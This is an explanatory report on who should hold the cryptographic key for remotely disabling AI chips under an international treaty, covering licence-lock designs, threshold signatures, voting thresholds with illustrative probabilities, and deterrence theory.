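# Who should hold the key to remote AI chip shutdown under an international treaty

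## How a chip lock works and who could hold its key

Remote shutdown of AI chips is a proposed way of enforcing an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Training and running the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators. Each chip would contain a lock that let it work only while an outside party kept authorising it. If a state broke the agreement, that party could stop authorising the state's chips. No treaty of this kind exists, and no country is known to run its data centres on chips with such a lock. Most of the detailed designs date from 2024 or later, and the published work on them covers circuits far more than who should control the locks.

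Suppose a state that belongs to an AI treaty has 100,000 locked chips in its data centres, all bought abroad, and announces that it is leaving the treaty. The chips are on its territory and under its guard, and it can cut every cable that links them to the outside world. The remaining members want the chips to stop working. The departing state is the target of the shutdown, and the key holder is the party that decides whether the state's chips continue to receive authorisation.

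### From the private key to a halted chip

The lock relies on public-key cryptography, which also protects online banking and uses a matched pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone can have the public key, which can check a signature but not make one. In one common scheme, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, the private key is a whole number *d* and the public key is a point *Q* = *dG*, which the owner computes by adding together *d* copies of a fixed point *G* on a curve. No computer known today can work back from *Q* to *d*, although a large quantum computer could. In discussions of who should hold the key to a chip lock, "the key" means the private key.

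*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a lock built into the chip. The lock works in four steps.

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero. A circuit on the chip generates a random 128-bit number, a "nonce" that serves once only, and the chip's owner forwards it to the key holder.
2. The key holder signs that number with the private key and returns the result. This signed message is the licence.
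3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into it. If the check succeeds, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
4. Every operation takes one unit off the allowance. At zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip that it controls.

The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence twice. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches one already licensed at about 10⁻²⁵, for a million chips over five years. (His inputs multiply out to a tenth of the licence total he gives, which makes the chance smaller still.)

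To shut down the departing state's chips, the key holder leaves their next requests unsigned. The chips stop when their remaining allowance runs out, so the key holder does not need to send anything to the data centres. The state cannot keep the chips running by cutting the cables, because a chip that receives nothing also uses up its allowance.

Engineers could build the reverse, a chip that runs until it receives a signed shutdown command. Petrie rejects this because nobody can reliably deliver such a command to chips in unknown places that their owner has shielded and disconnected. He calls the licence lock a deadman's switch, like the handle that a train driver has to keep pressing. But if a war or a software fault puts the key holder out of action, a licence lock stops every chip, including those of states that have kept to the treaty, whereas chips that wait for a shutdown command would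 keep running.

Signing would also have to be automatic. Petrie assumes, in his estimate of repeated numbers, that each chip has a thousand separate locks and that each lock receives two licences a day. At that rate, the target's 100,000 chips would produce 200 million requests a day, too many for any committee to consider one by one. The key holder would run a machine that signs by default, and would order a shutdown by changing that machine's instructions for one group of chips.

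### Firmware in 2024, thousands of circuits in 2025

Before the built-in lock, Petrie (2024) described a simpler design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Manufacturers could add it to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a set number of clock cycles, 10¹⁵ in his example. The chip records the serial numbers of used licences and accepts only higher ones. Petrie had United States export controls in mind, not a treaty. He roughly guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment within a year. Public documentation suggested to him that Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, already had the security features the scheme most needs.

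An attacker would have to defeat the firmware version at only a few points. Somebody with the chip in hand and good equipment might manage it, although Petrie thought this would be difficult to do reliably on thousands of chips. To make such attacks harder, his 2025 design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each with its own random-number generator, signature check and allowance. Each block also performs a simple but necessary function, such as addition or routing data, and stops performing it when its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks would take up little of the chip's area. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

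The main attacker in Petrie's threat model is a non-state group with perhaps a billion dollars that wants to unlock chips in secret. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. He includes a state that openly attacks chips in its possession only as the "ambitious" case. This matters for a treaty because a departing state fits that case. It has announced its exit, may have its own chip engineers, and has no reason to hide what it is doing.

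### What engineers have built so far

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete lock, though many of the components are ordinary. Petrie's 2025 design draws on published signature circuits of under 9,000 logic gates and random-number generators of about 70 transistors. Licences similar to the one a lock would use are already sold commercially. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. *Hardware Backed Compute Governance*, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes a proof of concept that the institute built with the start-up Mithril Security on existing secure hardware. That project was designed to protect a valuable AI model while an untrusted customer runs it, rather than to stop a chip.

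*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed twenty such mechanisms and classed embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It put joint cryptographic control of training runs by several parties one class lower, as speculative. No research paper seems to have reported a prototype between then and October 2026, though a firm could have built one without publishing.

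Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates the timeline for a related proposal, flexHEG, which puts a rule-checking processor and a sealed enclosure around each AI chip. It estimates that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in advanced AI development. A manufacturer that started in late 2026 would reach that point between 2030 and 2034. Until then, the target of a shutdown would still own useful chips with no lock.

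The weakest part of the case for a chip lock is how well it would resist a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges the relevant security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, and adds that a serious flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper evidence rather than perfect resistance, since nuclear inspectors already rely on seals and checks that reveal interference after the fact. That seems sensible for a state that wants to remain in the treaty and fears discovery, but it does little against one that has already left. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that detecting interference is enough to verify what chips have done, but that guaranteeing how they will be used requires hardware that disables itself before an attacker gets round it. Remote shutdown after a state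 leaves the treaty would need this stronger protection.

### What the lock decides in advance

Whoever holds the key, a shutdown would be delayed, because licences already issued stay valid and the chips run until they have used them up. Petrie's example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts just under six days on a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second. For the 2025 design, he suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. Hardware limits can force longer periods, since firmware-locked chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording used licences. If each licence takes one bit, a hundred bits spread over five years would allow one licence every eighteen days. Shorter licences mean owners must renew more often, which O'Gara and colleagues note has both advantages and drawbacks for governance.

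The target also has some control over the delay. In both of Petrie's designs the allowance measures work done, not calendar time, so a government could idle most of its chips and use the remaining allowance on the projects it values most. With firmware licences, it could also save up unused ones before announcing its exit. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. A week's delay leaves time for talks but also gives the target time to act.

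Selective shutdown means stopping one state's chips while others keep running. The 2024 design allows this directly, because every licence names a chip. The 2025 blocks make it harder, because their random numbers don't show which chip or country produced them, and a state friendly to the target could submit the target's requests with its own. The key holder would need a register of chips and a way to check requests against it. Separate keys for separate batches of chips would also help, though Petrie recommends them for another reason, to limit the damage from a theft. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a lock that shuts a chip down unless the chip can verify that it is near an approved server. Whoever owns the servers can exclude a region but cannot single out particular chips within it.

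A licence lock is reversible. Withholding a licence doesn't damage the chips, and if the departing state returns to the treaty, the key holder can sign a new licence and restart them. The target loses time and perhaps some unsaved work. However, some designs respond to physical tampering by permanently disabling the chip, so a target that tried to force its locks during a shutdown might destroy its own hardware. Designers can also make the shutdown partial. Ansari cites a scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to one per cent of its performance. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small clusters, and uses that the authorities have already approved as safe, could stay permitted even during a shutdown. A shutdown would then stop new training without taking down every service that depends on AI.

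Anyone who steals the key can produce unlimited valid licences, so the target's chips would run regardless of what the key holder decided. A stolen key is also hard to replace. In the 2025 design the public key is part of the circuit, so chips already in use can never switch to a new one. In the firmware design an update could deliver a new key, but the target would have no reason to install it. Petrie's precautions include specialised storage devices, strict physical security and a rule that several parties must cooperate to use the key.

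The firmware version has another weakness, because the manufacturer signs the firmware with its own private key, and anyone with that key can write firmware that ignores licences. The chip maker, and any government that can give it orders, could therefore bypass the lock even if someone else signed the licences. Wiring the public key into the circuit prevents this, but every party must then trust the people who designed and made the chip.

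Destroying the key has the opposite effect to stealing it. If every copy were lost, no one could sign another licence, and all chips that depended on the key would stop permanently, even in states that complied with the treaty. A state that expected to lose its own chips anyway might see some advantage in disabling everyone else's too. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup would also need guarding.

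### Four possible holders

The designers of chip locks mostly don't specify who should hold the key. In 2024 Petrie declined to name the regulator that would sign licences, but said it should probably not be a chip manufacturer, because manufacturers have commercial reasons to avoid refusing customers. In 2025 he treated the decision to authorise as outside his paper's scope. The wider literature contains four main candidates.

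A supplier state has firms that design or make the chips, and it can give those firms orders. Today this mainly means the United States. O'Gara and colleagues report that Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch firm ASML is a leading source of the machinery, so most of the supply chain lies in the United States or in countries friendly to it. A supplier state needs no new institution, because its national regulator could sign licences much as it now approves exports. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because concentrated authority becomes a single point of geopolitical leverage, which many states will not accept. A supplier state that left the treaty could also go on signing licences for its own chips.

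A consortium is a group of states that decide together and run one signing service. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions a similar arrangement for overseeing chip supply, "a coordinated regime among major chip-producing nations", as an alternative to a formal treaty organisation. The members might vote on each shutdown, but nothing in the lock would enforce the result. The single key would still be in a machine on one member's territory, and that member could in principle sign licences for the target after being outvoted. The others would have to trust that member or keep their own staff in the room with the machine.

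An international agency would have its own staff and legal mandate and would answer to the treaty's members collectively. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, that sets quotas, issues licences and can refuse to renew them. An agency that also inspected data centres and kept the register of chips would already have much of the evidence needed to decide on a shutdown. Its signing machines would still be in a host country, and governments would fund it, possibly including the target government until the shutdown was announced.

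Several parties could instead hold the key jointly, so that none of them can issue a licence alone. One method is a threshold signature, which requires a minimum number of them to take part. The parties could be governments, agencies, firms or a mixture, and the departing state might be one of them. This differs from a consortium because the mathematics enforces the agreed rule, so a member that lost a vote could not sign by itself. Petrie raised the general idea in 2024 as a protection against leaked keys, and gave the example of requiring two-thirds of an approved group of regulators. Ansari lists open questions, including how to choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys and what should happen when one of them fails to respond.

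### Credibility, abuse and escalation

The first of three tests for choosing among these holders is credibility, which is how likely the target government thinks it is that the key holder would carry out the shutdown. A threat that the government believes may keep it in the treaty without a shutdown. Credibility depends partly on the lock, because a government whose engineers expect to break it within a month will care little who has the key. It also depends on the holder, which may hesitate because it fears retaliation, because its own firms would lose business or because its members disagree.

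Abuse means using or threatening a shutdown for a purpose the treaty does not allow. For instance, a key holder might slow licence renewals during a trade dispute and blame a technical fault. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which supports such systems, says that a global regime for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". Its main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. It also says that chips which only verify behaviour, and cannot stop anything, would give governments no new means of coercion. A treaty that relied on verification alone would therefore avoid most of the risk of abuse, which comes from the lock.

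Escalation means the target turns to more dangerous action, such as a cyberattack, the seizure of foreign property, economic retaliation or military force, either after a shutdown or because it expects one. Aarne and Petrie discuss a related fear, that one state might secretly find a way round the locks and block any change that would free the others. Those others might then take drastic and destabilising steps to avoid falling behind, and the possibility alone could keep important states out of such an agreement. A government watching its chips run down over six days is in a similar position, but with a deadline. The choice of key holder affects what that government can do in the time it has, because attacking or bargaining over a single signing centre in a rival's capital is very different from doing so over a dozen key shares in a dozen countries.

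## Splitting the key among several parties

The private key behind a chip lock is a number, and several parties can share control of it using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method turns a secret into *n* shares, so that any *k* of them recover the secret while *k* − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. Dividing the key's digits among the parties works badly by comparison. If three parties each held a third of the digits, all three would have to cooperate to sign, and any two would have only the remaining third to guess.

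### Shamir's method in small numbers

The method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The person setting this up, called the dealer, picks a random slope, say 5, and writes down the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x*. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The first party receives *f*(1) = 12, which becomes 1. The second receives *f*(2) = 17, which becomes 6, and the third receives *f*(3) = 22, which becomes 0. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0, which the dealer gives to nobody.

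The first two parties can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. The first party alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 1 modulo 11. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that fact with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share does not help the party guess the secret, however much computing power it has. The dealer can require three parties by using a parabola instead of a line, or *k* parties by using a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Real keys have more than 70 digits, but the arithmetic is the same.

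Splitting a key into shares is enough to store it safely, but not to run a lock that needs new licences every day, because *k* parties would have to pool their shares and rebuild the key before they could sign. The machine that rebuilt the key could keep a copy, which would let its owner sign alone after the first licence.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures avoid the need to rebuild the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one way to make them. The document, RFC 9591, is informational, not an official internet standard. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which use the same kind of curve arithmetic as the signatures in Petrie's chip lock.

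To make an ordinary Schnorr signature, the holder of the private key *d* picks a fresh random number *r* and publishes the point *R* = *rG*. The holder then hashes *R*, the public key *Q* and the message together to get a number *c*, and returns *z* = *r* + *cd*. Anyone can check that *zG* = *R* + *cQ*. Computing *z* takes only multiplication and addition, so two people can each compute part of it.

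In the small example, the first two parties could recover *d* as 2*d*₁ − *d*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their shares. They don't do this. The first party instead returns *r*₁ + 2*cd*₁ and the second returns *r*₂ − *cd*₂. If *c* is 3 and their random numbers are 4 and 9, the first sends 4 + 6 = 10 and the second sends 9 − 18 = −9, or 2. The total is 12, or 1 modulo 11. A single signer who knew that the key was 7, and whose random number was 13, would have computed 13 + 21 = 34, which is also 1. The parties have made a valid signature, and neither has seen the other's share or the key. (FROST gives each signer two random numbers and ties them to the message and the list of signers, which blocks a forgery that worked against earlier schemes.)

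A chip would check the combined signature against one public key, as if one party had signed. The circuit therefore stays the same size however many parties hold shares, but it cannot identify which of them took part.

The full key may still exist in one place at the start. Connolly and colleagues describe an arrangement where a trusted dealer creates the key, hands out the shares and then deletes everything. They also mention distributed key generation, in which the parties create their shares together and no one ever has the full key. A treaty among rivals would seem to need distributed generation, because no government acting as dealer could prove to the others that it had kept no copy.

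An attacker who controls *k* − 1 signers still cannot forge a signature, provided that the set-up was honest and the attacker has no large quantum computer. This guarantee covers only the parts of a chip that check public-key signatures. Petrie recommends backup blocks that use other methods, some of which compare a secret stored on the chip with a copy held by the authoriser. Whoever held those copies could pass these checks without a threshold signature, so the parties would need another way to divide the copies.

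The guarantee also does not cover signers who refuse. A run of FROST fails if any signer who starts it sends a faulty contribution or stops responding. The protocol can identify who sent a faulty contribution, but the surrounding system must detect a signer who stops responding. The others can then try again with a different group, and a separate protocol called ROAST is designed to handle such failures. A failed run only delays a payment when a company uses FROST to share control of digital currency, but enough failed runs in a licence lock would shut down the chips.

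This gives unexpected power to the coordinator, the machine that passes messages between the signers. It has no share of the key and can't forge anything, but it could stop the chips by not forwarding their requests. Connolly and colleagues assume it will forward them. They also outline a version without a coordinator, in which every signer communicates with every other. The parties to a treaty would probably want that version or several competing coordinators.

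The signers must also know what they are signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each one check a message before contributing to its signature. For a chip licence, that means comparing each request with the register of chips. If only one party kept the register, that party could decide whose chips stopped, however many parties held shares of the key. Each signer would therefore want its own copy of the register and its own way of checking that the copy is accurate.

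All of this cryptography ensures only that enough key holders have signed. A signature is equally valid whether the holder gave it after studying an inspection report, after taking a bribe or under threat, and a refusal doesn't show the holder's reasons. The parties still have to settle by other means whether the target broke the treaty and whether a shutdown is a proportionate response.

### Why refusals matter more than signatures

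With a licence lock, signing keeps the chips running, and they stop when fewer than *k* parties are willing to sign. This reverses the usual assumption among people who use threshold signatures, who think of signing as the dangerous act, such as sending money, and so treat a higher *k* as safer.

A licence that needs *k* of *n* signatures cannot be issued once *n* − *k* + 1 holders refuse. With five holders and *k* = 4, two refusals leave only three signatures. The smallest group that can block a licence is called the blocking group. To require at least *m* holders to agree before any shutdown, a treaty would have to set *k* = *n* − *m* + 1. With an off command, a signed message that tells a chip to stop, shutdown would instead need *k* signatures.

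The number of holders needed to issue a licence and the number needed to block one always add up to one more than the total number of holders. Requiring more shares to issue a licence therefore makes it harder to steal enough to run chips illegally, but easier for a few holders to stop everybody. Under Petrie's earlier suggestion of requiring two-thirds of an approved group of regulators, a thief would need six shares if there were nine regulators, but four regulators could shut down any chip that depended on the key. The only way to raise both numbers is to add holders.

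If *n* − *k* + 1 parties lose their shares in a fire or a war and have no backups, the chips stop for good, as if someone had destroyed the whole key. At *k* = *n*, the loss of one share is enough. A shutdown caused by refusals can be reversed, because the parties that refused can start signing again.

### A worked case with five holders

Nobody has data on how key holders behave, so the following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of these effects. Five parties hold one share each, and a dispute arises over whether a state has broken the treaty. Each party decides once, independently, whether to stop signing for that state. The probability that a party refuses to sign is 0.05 if the state has complied and 0.7 if it has broken the treaty.

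If each party has a chance *p* of refusing, the chance of a shutdown is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *pʲ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for *j* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*, where *j* is the number of refusals and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* parties from *n*. With *n* = 5 and *k* = 3, a shutdown requires at least three refusals. In a justified case, where *p* = 0.7, its chance is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 0.84.

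| Signatures a licence needs (*k*) | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of wrongful shutdown | Chance of justified shutdown | Justified, if the target holds one share | Justified, if willingness is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00003 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
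| One outside holder | 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

*All probabilities are illustrative.*

At *k* = 1 any party can keep the target's chips running, so a shutdown requires all five to refuse. Wrongful shutdowns almost disappear, but so do most justified ones. At *k* = 5 a single refusal is enough to cause a shutdown. Shutdown is then nearly certain when it is justified, but it also happens in almost a quarter of disputes in which the accused state has complied. At *k* = 3 the group does better than a single holder on both measures. The probability of a wrongful shutdown is about 0.001 rather than 0.05, and the probability of a justified one is about 0.84 rather than 0.70. Over twenty disputes in which the accused state had complied, a single holder would have about a 64 per cent chance of causing at least one wrongful shutdown, and the majority of five about a 2 per cent chance.

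The target may well be one of the five holders, since a powerful state could demand a share as a condition of joining. It would always sign to license its own chips. At *k* = 3, a shutdown would then require three of the other four to refuse, and the chance of a justified shutdown would fall from 0.84 to 0.65, which is worse than with a single outside holder. At *k* = 1, the target's signature alone would make a shutdown impossible. Holding a share would also help its spies, who at *k* = 3 would need only two more shares to license its chips indefinitely.

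Everything so far assumes that the holders are fairly willing to act. If each would act in a justified case with probability only 0.4, perhaps because each fears retaliation, a majority of five would act with probability 0.32, and a single holder would do better, at 0.40. A majority strengthens whichever tendency its members already have, so it outperforms a single holder only if each member's probability of acting is above 0.5. When the target holds one of the five shares and *k* = 3, the other four must each have a probability above about 0.77 for the group to outperform one outside party.

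On this table's figures, *k* = 4 beats the single holder in every column, even when the target is one of the five holders. But it also lets any two holders stop any state's chips. The figures are calculated as if those two would make the same mistake only by chance, whereas governments that share an alliance, an enemy or a trade dispute don't decide independently.

### When the holders are allies

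If three of the five holders always vote together, they decide every case at *k* = 3. The illustrative chance of a wrongful shutdown then returns to 0.05 and that of a justified one to 0.70, as if one party held the key. This makes a wrongful shutdown more than forty times as likely as with independent holders. If only two of the five vote together, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 0.007, six times the figure for independent holders, and the chance of a justified one is 0.78, lower than with independent holders.

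Alliances can also protect the target. If the target and a loyal ally each hold a share, the target's chips shut down only if all three remaining parties refuse to sign, which happens with probability 0.34. With two loyal allies, the target's side has the three signatures needed to keep the chips running, so the other parties can't shut them down. At *k* = 4, a target with one ally could still lose its chips if any two of the other three parties refused.

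The number of shares is therefore of little use without a list of who holds them. Giving one country several shares under different names would not help much. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect the state would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. Holders with no political ties might also make the same mistake, for instance if all five relied on the same faulty inspection report.

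Aarne and Petrie apply similar reasoning to the hardware. Two blocs that distrust each other could each build a security processor for the same device, which would lock down whenever the two processors' outputs disagreed. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to get round the rules. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. However, either bloc could stop the device by itself by making its processor deliberately give the wrong output.

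### Aarne and Petrie's signing rules

Treaty proposals often include a way to disable AI chips but give little detail on who would hold the signing key. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four and offline licensing in three. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie's 2025 report on flexHEG, the proposed rule-checking hardware for AI chips, covers the politics of who signs in more depth. An appendix sets out several possible signing rules and how states might exploit each.

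The rules concern firmware updates, which contain the current restrictions on what chips may compute. A device would accept an update only with the right signatures. Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, or after one month in the early versions, and a device with an expired update would lock down. Refusing to sign the next update would therefore work much like refusing a licence, except that one update would serve all devices. An onboard clock would measure the time, so a state could not stretch its allowance by leaving most of its chips idle, as it could under Petrie's licences.

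In the basic version, every member of a small group of approvers must sign each update. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states might share one seat. Unanimity protects each approver from new rules aimed at it. But rules can then tighten only as fast as the approver least worried about AI risk allows, and adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them is unworried. Negotiations would also slow down, possibly too much for a technology that changes quickly.

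The alternative is voting, with *k* of *n* votes enough to pass an update. States could have different numbers of votes, and a large company might bargain for a vote of its own. Aarne and Petrie worry that a majority could write rules against a minority, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block any update. They put that number at *n* − *k*, but it should be one higher, since withholding *n* − *k* votes still leaves the *k* needed to pass an update.

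Under the unanimous rule, one approver could let the expiry deadline approach and demand concessions before it signed. Aarne and Petrie think this would be especially dangerous if that approver had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the existing update. If any single approver can do so, hostage-taking no longer works, but a state could publicly agree to a stricter update while secretly extending the old one for some of its data centres. Requiring a majority makes such cheating harder but allows hostage-taking again. With three approvers, any two could withhold an extension and make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this as a way for weaker members to obtain a fairer division of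 benefits or stricter safety rules.

They suggest two technical aids. Chips could prove remotely which update they are running, though a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Each approver's private key could also be kept in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting updates. The device's detailed design is still an open question.

Another response is to accept the veto. Aarne and Petrie point out that advanced AI might affect everyone, which could justify requiring the consent of all the main stakeholders. They think this is more feasible if the veto covers only chips used for research and development, so that a dispute doesn't stop hospitals or other services that run on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a related option in its plan for a Secure Chips Agreement among chip-producing states.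 Several parties would have to sign before a frontier training run could begin. A refusal would prevent the new run without interrupting existing services.

The appendix also returns to the idea of always permitting small workloads, so that a chip whose update had expired would fall back to this baseline instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. A generous baseline would leave less to gain from hostage-taking, might remove the need for extensions, and would make voting more acceptable to states without a veto. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research, and they expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

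Aarne and Petrie propose the opposite threshold for operating licences, which can single out one user's chips. A licence from any one of a set of major states would be enough (*k* = 1), so all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. The basic rule for updates is *k* = *n*. Both rules let a single major state prevent a new restriction, because a new update can add restrictions, while a licence lifts one.

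That is a strong protection against abuse, but it means a shutdown could not be used against any state in the set, because that state would sign its own licences. If the United States and China were both in the set, neither could lose its chips this way, and each could also protect friendly governments. The threat would be credible only against a state that could not sign licences and had no ally willing to sign for it.

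Aarne and Petrie also suggest denying licences to chips reported as lost, to rebuild confidence when a government might be running them in secret. The same rule weakens this safeguard, because a government that could sign alone could quietly license the missing chips itself. The treaty would need a higher threshold for chips reported missing, or a public record of every licence. The hardware could probably support different thresholds for different purposes, since Petrie and Aarne already envisage different approvers for different types of update.

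### Buterin's signature for every chip at once

Most of these difficulties arise because the key holders can single out one state. In *d/acc*, a post on his website dated 5 January 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a system that would prevent this. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to a device, so any set that kept one machine running would keep all of them running. If one body refused to sign, all the machines would stop.

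Buterin would support an emergency pause button only if he became convinced that liability rules were not enough. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI systems began to do things that risked catastrophe. He excluded consumer hardware, and thought the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to it.

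He favours all-or-nothing signatures mainly because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. They could add such exemptions to a legal shutdown order one by one, but would have no practical way to add them to a signature that works on every device. He also criticises export controls for trusting only one side, and says that any limits should apply equally to everyone.

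Buterin's design also makes signing simpler. His three bodies would produce 156 signatures a year in total, few enough for people to debate each one, whereas Petrie's licences would be so numerous that machines would have to sign them by default. But the chips would need a reliable clock or some other way to recognise an old signature, because a message meant for all of them can't include a random number from each.

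The scheme fails as a way to enforce a treaty against one member. Suppose again that a state with 100,000 locked chips leaves. The three bodies could stop those chips only by stopping everyone else's too. If they kept signing for the remaining members, the departing state could copy the published signatures and use them, even if it had to carry them into the data centre by hand. A government that expected the others to keep their own data centres running would have little reason to fear a shutdown.

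The lack of selectivity protects against some kinds of abuse, such as using the lock to pressure a single rival during a trade dispute. But the scheme is more exposed to a mistaken or captured signatory, because one refusal out of three is enough to stop the chips. With the same invented probabilities as before, three independent bodies would stop the chips in 14 per cent of disputes where they should keep running and in 97 per cent of disputes where they should stop. Both figures are probably too high for this case, because a body that refused would also halt its own supporters' data centres.

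A worldwide stop would also affect states unequally. Those most dependent on AI would lose the most, and a state with a large stock of older, unlocked chips would gain an advantage over the others. Buterin accepts that 1 to 10 per cent of computing power would escape the stop, and the balance between states during a pause would depend heavily on who owned that share. He also describes the pause button as a temporary measure, since he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

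## What formal models say about threats, abuse and escalation

Much of the theory of threats between states goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from acting, from compellence, which aims to make an opponent act. A treaty that warns members they will lose their chips if they leave is an attempt at deterrence. Once a state has left and its chips are running down, the key holder is trying to compel it to return. Schelling thought compellence was usually harder, because the opponent has to give way in public and the threat needs a deadline. A licence lock at least provides the deadline, which is when the allowance runs out.

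Schelling also argued that a threat needs a matching promise. Threatening to shoot an intruder who takes another step achieves nothing if the intruder expects to be shot anyway. With a chip lock, the promise is that states complying with the treaty can go on using their chips.

A new key holder would also have no record of carrying out its threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the opposing sides. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The few threats that deterred came from players that had already shown they would follow through. This is weak evidence about how states would behave, but a key holder might build such a record through a partial or brief shutdown.

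### Two conditions for a shutdown threat

Let *s* be the probability that the key holder shuts down the chips of a state that leaves the treaty, *L* the state's loss from a shutdown, and *G* its gain from leaving. Leaving is then worth *G* − *sL* on average. If staying is safe and worth zero, the state stays when *sL* > *G*.

A compliant state instead chooses whether to act against the lock in advance, for example by breaking the circuits, hoarding unlocked chips or attacking the signing centre. Let *w* be the probability that the key holder wrongly shuts down the state's chips, and *c* what the state would lose by acting. If acting would protect it fully, the state acts when *wL* > *c*.

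Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss is 100, the gain from leaving is 75 and the cost of acting is 3. The threat then deters exit only if *s* is above 0.75, and compliant states leave the lock alone only if *w* is below 0.03. The table applies both tests to the earlier example, in which each holder independently refuses to sign with probability 0.7 in a justified case and 0.05 in an unjustified one.

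| Arrangement | Shutdown after exit (*s*) | Deters exit? | Wrongful shutdown (*w*) | Compliant state leaves the lock alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outside holder | 0.70 | No | 0.05 | No |
| Five holders, five refusals needed | 0.17 | No | 0.0000003 | Yes |
| Five holders, four refusals needed | 0.53 | No | 0.00003 | Yes |
| Five holders, three refusals needed | 0.84 | Yes | 0.001 | Yes |
| Five holders, two refusals needed | 0.97 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
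| Five holders, one refusal needed | 0.998 | Yes | 0.23 | No |
| Three refusals needed, target holds a share | 0.65 | No | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Two refusals needed, target holds a share | 0.92 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| Three refusals needed, two holders always agree | 0.78 | Yes | 0.007 | Yes |
| Two refusals needed, two holders always agree | 0.94 | Yes | 0.06 | No |

*All probabilities are illustrative.*

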